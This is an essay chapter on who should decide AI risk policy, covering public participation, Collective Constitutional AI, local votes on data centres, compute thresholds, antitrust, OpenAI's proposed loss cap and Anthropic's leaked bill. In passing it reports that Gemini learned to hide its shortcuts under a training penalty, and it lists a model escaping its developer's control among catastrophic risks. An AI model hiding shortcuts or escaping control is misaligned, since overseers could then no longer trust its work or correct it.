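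Affected people may also know things that experts don't. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, British officials restricted sheep sales in the Cumbrian hills and expected the problem to pass in about three weeks. Their scientists had assumed that the soil would lock radioactive caesium away, as lowland clay does, but the hill peat kept passing it to the grass. The last restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that farmers had warned the scientists that one of their trials would fail because hill sheep lose condition in pens. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. The farmers still needed the scientists, because they could not have measured the caesium themselves.

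Physicists faced a purer version of the problem in 1999, when critics asked whether a new particle collider in New York might create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. One team calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 in 100 million, and found this reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population at the time:

$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120$$

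The limit therefore allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, which no laboratory would accept from an ordinary experiment. The true risk was probably far lower. But Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the acceptable level of risk depended on the "personal risk criteria" of scientists the laboratories had chosen to consult. The physicists were the right people to estimate the probability, but their training gave them no special authority over how much risk everyone else should accept.

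### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) separates what people decide from how they decide it and who gets to decide. A decision can serve a good purpose and still be illegitimate if the process was unfair or the people who made it had no right to do so. Lazar thinks this matters more as computing increases the degree, scope and concentration of power. A platform that slightly changes what each person reads can greatly affect a country's politics.

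Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release may have been correct, but nobody outside the company had authorised it to decide who should have such a powerful hacking tool. By contrast, Germany's parliament voted by a large majority in 2011 to close the country's nuclear plants, with broad public support. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the closures had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power and polluted the air.

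Lazar concludes that people who govern through AI owe an explanation to the whole political community, in addition to anything they owe the individuals they affect. A rejected job applicant might want to know what to change next time, but citizens need to know whether the software's decisions are based on good reasons and whether anyone had the right to use it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes Lazar's view as requiring those who govern to show that the training data are suitable evidence and that the decision-making process is robust.

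Some decisions can be legitimate without a public vote. Many parliaments let central bankers set interest rates, but they define the bankers' task and can take the power back. An expert AI agency could be legitimate on the same terms. An aggregative consequentialist would ask only whether such an agency produced better results, including people's willingness to obey it.

### Consultation and control

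In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programme for poor city neighbourhoods, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups, and the table adds examples from AI.

| Group | Rungs, from the top | Example |
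|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | A works council can block monitoring software until the employer agrees to terms |
| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, informing | A company surveys users about its chatbot and then decides for itself |
| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | A developer puts residents on a powerless committee to make a project look popular |

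People who are only consulted may get what they want, but they can't do anything if the company ignores them. Arnstein's ladder ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people, but it doesn't show how much power people should have over a given decision. Arnstein also acknowledged that the powerful and the powerless are both divided groups, so giving "the community" control may leave some of its members out.

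Mona Sloane and colleagues applied this kind of criticism to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and warned of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels pictures to prove they are not a robot is doing unpaid work for an AI developer, and calling it participation hides that. Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise such work, adapt consultation to its setting, and build long-term relationships when they claim to pursue justice. Companies have a reason to resist because they profit from products that work the same way everywhere.

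*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, describes how large American companies invited people to help design office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the process was very unlikely to give the participants any power. The paper contrasts this with a 2018 project in New Zealand, in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated about 300 hours of their language in ten days. They did much the same work as other data labellers, but the Māori broadcaster that organised the project kept control of the recordings and used them to build its own speech recognition tools.

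### Who defines a catastrophe

Two researchers made a similar complaint about their own field, the study of human extinction. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at a comparable centre in Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field relies on a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being.

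They say that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. The survey of philosophers is weaker evidence than it looks, because even deontology, the most popular theory, had only 25.9%, so no moral theory would make the field representative.

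Their point about definitions is better. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of peaceful, equal life without major new technology belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Many people would consider the first future a success. This complicates the idea that experts should estimate a risk and the public should decide whether to accept it, because the experts' values have already shaped what they count as a risk.

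Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. They also want a more diverse field, and policy recommendations that go through deliberative assemblies and wait for ordinary citizens' approval. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements than small groups of experts, and that voters would block extreme measures because they would suffer the effects. They cite the complaint that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops only as evidence that citizens take catastrophes seriously. But the German deaths suggest that caution about one danger can increase another.

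Cremer wrote in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Staff at several funders, including Open Philanthropy, replied that such criticism would not count against anyone. Both accounts may be true, since researchers can censor themselves even when no funder has threatened them. Other commenters found the paper too broad, and one pointed out that it doesn't explain how to include future generations in a democratic process. That is a serious gap, because a vote today excludes most of the people whom longtermists want to protect.

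People can also reject techno-utopianism and still take extinction seriously, because the case for preventing it can hold even if only people alive today matter morally. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies more to which futures and remedies researchers favour than to whether extinction deserves study.

### A constitution by a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, an AI uses them to judge which of two answers is better, and the model learns from those judgements. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

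The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, but could not select for race. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They began with 21 examples from the researchers, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they thought irrelevant, which left 275.

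Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group B})$$

A statement supported by 90% of each group scores 0.81, which is above the cutoff of about 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 60% of group B scores 0.57 and fails. If group A is twice as large as group B, 83% of all participants support the rejected statement.

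*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the approach more democratic but warns that it is a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that forms one of the two groups, but not a small minority spread across both, such as people with a rare disability. It also removes the questions on which the two groups disagree, including many political ones.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

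These differences suggest that the public's input changed the model, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated this. The experiment was a consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk, but not whether Anthropic should build more powerful ones or who should profit from them, and Anthropic had no duty to use their list.

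The experiment had a small lasting effect. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle on disability rights from the public's list to Claude's constitution, but it replaced the whole document in January 2026. The new version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), lists five Anthropic employees and "several Claude models" among its authors, and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. Two of the five, Carlsmith and Karnofsky, came from Open Philanthropy. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside contributors, including two Catholic clergymen. Nobody chose these contributors to represent the public, though they may have improved the document, and the acknowledgements don't mention a public panel. The legal publication Lawfare wrote that the constitution's importance would depend partly on which outside groups can shape it.

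### Experts who answer to governments

Public bodies offer experts a more accountable role. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute work for a government department, whose minister answers to Parliament. They test companies' models by agreement, sometimes before release. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report summarises the evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments.

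The institute can examine models that outsiders can't, but one government sets its priorities. When ministers decided that it would not focus on bias, people harmed by biased software had no special say. The report is harder for one government to steer, but its writers have less access to unreleased models. In both arrangements, experts advise, politicians decide, and affected people have little influence between elections.

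Denmark has held "consensus conferences" on new technologies since the 1980s. About fifteen ordinary citizens study a subject, choose which experts to question and write recommendations for parliament. These conferences show that technical difficulty doesn't rule out public participation. But parliament doesn't have to follow the recommendations, so the citizens are still only consulted.

### Towns that can say no

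American towns have gone further by letting residents decide by vote. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (J. Williams, 2026) reports that voters chose to restrict data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures decided on 3 November 2026. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the exception and reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data centres. Most reports count ten states with such measures, but *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen.

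Ten cities and villages in Ohio voted on charter amendments to restrict large data centres. All ten approved them, some with more than 70% of the vote. Political groups funded by the AI industry spent millions of dollars on races around the country, with little success. The new governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data-centre construction.

The result doesn't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. Citizens started more than half of the measures, and people usually gather signatures where residents are already angry. The measures in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also differed in force, ranging from bans, limits on electricity use and zoning votes to non-binding advisory questions.

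These votes were not about losing control of AI either. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. AI safety advocates might welcome the votes because they could slow AI down, but a developer that offered cheap power and a quiet data center might win the next vote.

Mahoney connects the votes to a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for a real say in whether polluting facilities go up near their homes. In Memphis, Black-led groups had fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre. Local vetoes could help such neighbourhoods, but they could also harm them if developers turned away by well-organised towns look for places where residents have less political influence. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour.

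A local vote also raises the problem of who counts as affected. Residents live with the noise and the bills, but most people who benefit from the computing live elsewhere. A consequentialist would want to count them too. But if everyone affected by a frontier model had a vote on it, the electorate would be most of the world, and no existing institution could hold such a vote.

### If the public disagrees

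The public currently agrees with many of AI safety's conclusions, whatever it thinks of the philosophy behind them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said this of competing with China, so politicians who say the race with China leaves no choice are appealing to a concern that fewer people share.

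Respondents rated how important each goal was, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up to achieve it. It also gives little support for leaving the matter to politicians, since 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who want a complete ban on superintelligence may therefore have to persuade the public or override it. If AI cured a common cancer, most voters might then vote to speed up development. Someone who objects to AI companies because the public never agreed to the danger would have to take that vote seriously, though the losing minority and the rest of the world would still not have agreed. A consequentialist who expected extinction would have a reason to resist the vote, which is what Cremer and Kemp fear.

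AI ethics faces the same test over policing. In a 2022 Pew survey, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. Critics who want to abolish it can reply that a majority has no right to vote away a minority's freedom, which limits democracy in the name of rights. They can instead reply that the people scanned most often should decide, but then they have to deal with disagreement among those people. In Gallup's 2020 poll, most Black Americans wanted the police presence in their area to stay the same or increase.

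Both communities would keep some decisions away from a simple majority. People in AI ethics would mostly protect rights, while people in AI safety would mostly protect against irreversible disasters. Constitutions do both, but that leaves open who should approve the constitution. Either community would be using public opinion as a tactic if it appealed to the public only when the polls favoured it.

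### Whether participation changes anything

The best test would compare similar decisions made with and without participation. The economist Benjamin Olken did this in 49 Indonesian villages, which chose local projects such as roads and wells. He randomly assigned some to vote directly and others to decide at meetings, which local leaders tended to dominate. The villages chose broadly similar projects either way, but people who had voted saw the decisions as more legitimate, were much more satisfied and were more willing to contribute.

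Participation may have larger effects when participants control a budget. Sónia Gonçalves found that Brazilian cities that let residents help set spending priorities between 1990 and 2004 spent more on health and sanitation and had fewer infant deaths. The cities chose to adopt the system, so they may have differed from others in ways she could not measure.

Researchers could compare electricity bills and pollution in towns that narrowly approved a data centre ban with those in towns that narrowly rejected one. There are few such towns to compare, because the November 2026 votes were lopsided. Researchers could still track whether developers moved the blocked projects, and to whose neighbourhoods.

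AI companies could test participation more easily. Anthropic could publish a draft of its next constitution, give a randomly selected panel of the public time to question the people who wrote it, and report which passages changed and why it rejected the panel's other requests. If it also promised beforehand to accept the panel's decision on some questions, outsiders could see whether it kept that promise when the panel disagreed with it. Sloane and colleagues propose a shared database of failed participation projects, which would help because companies have little reason to publicise a consultation that changed nothing.

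## Antitrust, rights law and capability thresholds

Structural critics tend to favour antitrust and rights law, while many people in AI safety favour capability thresholds. Antitrust law limits how much economic power companies can gather. Rights-based regulation protects people from particular uses of AI, such as biased hiring, and lets them seek redress. A capability threshold imposes duties on developers once a model passes a set level of ability, or of computing power as a stand-in for ability.

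### Counting operations

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the standard case for thresholds in "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that nobody can recall a model once copies spread, so they wanted regulators to act before release, through safety standards, registration and possibly licences. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which gave critics reason to ask whether licences would also protect those companies from new competitors.

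Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations its training will take:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Take two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 400 billion:

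$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, so only the larger of the two models faces the extra duties. Neither model reaches the $10^{26}$ threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

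| Law | Whom the main duties bind | What they must do | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above $10^{25}$ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
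| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state's law now lets officials block a model, but the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw one.

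Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argued in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy" (2024) that computing power is a poor guide to risk. Better data and methods let newer, smaller models outperform older, larger ones, and a trained model can produce better results by reasoning for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. DeepSeek's V3 model supports her argument. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built on V3 to make the model that triggered a fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025.

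Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in "Training Compute Thresholds" (2024), but only as a first filter. They argued that developers can easily calculate compute before training, outsiders can check it, and a threshold spares most small companies and universities. In their view, regulators should then test the models above the threshold and base further duties on the results. The EU partly follows this approach. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous.

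A filter can flag some harmless models, because testing will clear them, but it has to catch the dangerous ones. If developers need half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train in 2023 would take about $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works only if regulators keep updating the threshold, which is close to what Hooker recommended.

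Thresholds miss most of the harms studied in AI ethics. The hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs used a tiny fraction of $10^{25}$ operations. Even a very large model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under California law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

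### Suing over a biased decision

American employers can break discrimination law without meaning to, through what lawyers call "disparate impact". In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs, because the requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to doing the work.

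Suppose hiring software accepts 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 60% of the white applicants' rate, below the 80% that federal agencies have used as a warning sign. The employer then has to show that the software measures something the job requires. Even if the employer shows this, applicants can win by pointing to another method that would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer people.

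Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time, once within an hour in the middle of the night. Workday denied discriminating and said employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but together they suggest that someone harmed by hiring software can sue the company that sells it to thousands of employers.

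Private lawsuits have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. But to sue, applicants have to suspect that software rejected them, and they need evidence about how it treated other people. Private citizens also can't sue for disparate impact under the civil-rights law that covers federally funded programmes, because of a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so people in the neighbourhoods PredPol targeted would have had to prove under that law that the police meant to discriminate.

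A ban on a particular use applies even if no victim comes forward. Since February 2025 the EU has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and software that uses only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban on crime prediction does not generally cover programs like PredPol, which predict where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them, so a seller may be able to avoid a ban by redesigning its product.

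Discrimination law also offers little remedy for harm that falls on everyone alike. If warehouse scanners push all workers equally hard, no group has suffered a disparate impact. And lawsuits usually come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic.

### Separating the cloud from the models

Antitrust officials can act before a merger does harm. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, the US government can ask a court to stop a merger that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must also notify officials of large deals and wait before completing them.

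AI companies can gain much of what a merger would give them without buying a rival. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Britain's competition authority decided the arrangement counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Merger control also does not cover power that a company builds itself, as Google did with its chips and data centres.

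A more drastic remedy is structural separation, which bars a company from competing with businesses that depend on it. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because railways that owned mines could favour their own coal over that of other mines. A similar rule for AI would make Google choose between renting out computers and building models, and make Amazon sell its stake in Anthropic. Start-ups would no longer have to buy computing power from a competitor that can see their plans.

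But an independent developer can still build a dangerous model, and companies in a competitive market can still sell biased hiring software. Many people in AI safety also fear that adding rivals intensifies racing, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A pause is also harder to arrange among more companies, because every pair of rivals has to trust each other, and five companies make ten pairs.

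That worry applies better to merger control than to separation. Blocking a merger keeps an extra competitor in the race, while separating cloud providers from model developers would cut developers off from some of their biggest investors. Other investors might replace that money, but probably not all of it at once, so separation could slow the race even if it left more companies in it.

### OpenAI's proposed cap

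OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that companies measure their models by how well they predict text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

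A lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on private computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the usual choice, the geometric mean probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

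Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could monitor them well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better data and methods as well as bigger computers, so it answers part of Hooker's criticism. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than computing power alone.

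In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied by publishing his own company's figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it describes a model before the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining and so misses much of what makes the model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

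According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also notes that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the companies' scores can't be compared. A company that chose harder-to-predict code would look further from the limit. Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A penalty during the training of Google's Gemini taught the model to hide its shortcuts, which gives some reason for concern.

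Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would achieve. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to them so directly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

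Halving the speed would still be a much bigger slowdown than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining. But the cap would be voluntary, and OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check the scores, as The Rupture Brief notes. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

### What Congress would take from the states

Most American AI law comes from the states, and companies would rather follow one national law than fifty state ones. A national law can override state or local laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption have since offered federal rules in exchange for it.

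Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models but not those on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. They would also need audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

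The draft would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones and add audits that SB 53 lacks. But California would lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which writers can use to find out whether a company took their work. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that most companies that merely use AI would have no direct duties under the bill.

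Development can also be hard to distinguish from use. If a state required a company to test hiring software for bias before selling it, the company could argue that the rule regulated development. Safety groups also opposed the trade. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties would vary with a developer's size. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators in September discussed stronger rules in exchange for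 overriding state AI laws. They wanted to make developers design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that disagreements over how far to go had already surfaced.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Politico published a draft of the company's own bill in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from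 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

California uses similar numbers to decide which risks a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could step in, and also required the danger to be imminent. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a deadly virus, but officials knew of no plot, a judge might find the danger foreseeable but not imminent.

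Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override the three states' safety laws and require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let officials set standards for them. Evaluators could win customers by being cheap and undemanding. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would leave civil-rights and child-safety laws in place, including the law behind Mobley's case.

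Hashim credits the draft with better rules on security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also had good reason to want a hearing before a judge, because the Trump administration had punished it for limiting military use of its models. But fear of political abuse doesn't explain why the draft would have told the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

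Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on preemption in its draft bill. Its head of federal affairs, in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing AI were too new to put into law. Mowshowitz answers that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill.

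### The fight over permits

Congress legislated faster on construction than on AI models. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits outside federal courts. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it very much a data-centre bill, since a shortage of power is the main obstacle to building data centres. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later (The White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*).

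The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It objected that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over Big Tech, in exchange for "token ratepayer protections". It also complained about the timing, which is fair, because voters had overwhelmingly backed local restrictions on data centres ten days earlier.

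"Bailout" is harder to justify, since the law also helps wind and solar farms and aims to make data centres pay for their own power. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that the law would help data centres somewhat, contrary to what some supporters said, but was not wholly in their favour. The changes Blum describes mostly affect energy projects, so many towns may keep their zoning powers over a data centre but lose ways to challenge the power line that serves it.

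For structural critics, this was a larger defeat than anything in the bills on AI models. People in AI safety who focus on tests and audits could easily have overlooked it, even though electricity supply also limits how fast companies can train models.

### Remedies that cross the divide

Some campaigners have used one community's tools for the other's aims. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek treaties. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) defends the idea against writers on the left who consider talk of extinction free advertising for AI companies. He compares them to villagers who conclude from false alarms that wolves don't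 exist.

A ban binds every developer in the country, including any the government owns, but it needs a definition of superintelligence that a company can apply before building one. A limit on loss might serve as a warning threshold, since Kaplan says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The ban also conflicts with Sanders's plan for a public fund that owns half of the largest AI companies. Investors value those companies partly for the more powerful AI they expect them to build, so the ban would probably reduce the fund's value.

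In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Consumer lawyers more often use this law against practices such as hidden fees. It lets courts order a company to stop a practice, and in many consumer cases judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, much as a consequentialist would.

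A suit of this kind faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, although California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to fight a practice. A judge may also hesitate to settle national policy in one case, and an order against five companies would not bind DeepSeek. Still, the plaintiffs don't need to wait for Congress. A law like Anthropic's leaked draft would have stopped state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, which could have blocked such suits.

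### Which tools fit together

Capability thresholds and rights law are compatible because they apply to different things. The EU's AI Act includes both, so a European company can face duties for training a huge model and a ban on using a small one to read its workers' emotions. In the United States they are treated as alternatives mainly because Congress offers one in exchange for the other. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

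Capability thresholds fit less well with antitrust, because the audits they trigger burden small companies more than large ones. An audit requirement that costs $10 million a year would use 2% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but only 0.02% if it is $50 billion. A revenue cutoff protects small companies from this cost, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Public funding for audits would ease the conflict without creating that exemption.

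Separating cloud businesses from model development could make thresholds easier to enforce. A cloud company can see when a customer rents enough chips for a very large training run. If it built no models, it would have less reason to hide such a run, and the developers who rent from it would have less reason to fear that it was spying on them.

A cap that regulators enforced on every company would also weaken the safety objection to breaking up large ones, because the extra rivals would gain nothing by racing past it. They could still race up to it or look for abilities it didn't measure. If the companies agreed on a cap themselves, without a law requiring it, their agreement could raise antitrust problems.

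## Whether rival companies may agree to slow down

In September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Many people in AI safety want such an agreement because no company can end the race alone. Many critics of corporate power think it looks like a cartel, in which rivals agree not to compete.

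### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. For most agreements they use the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal (*per se*), whatever the companies' reasons. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply.

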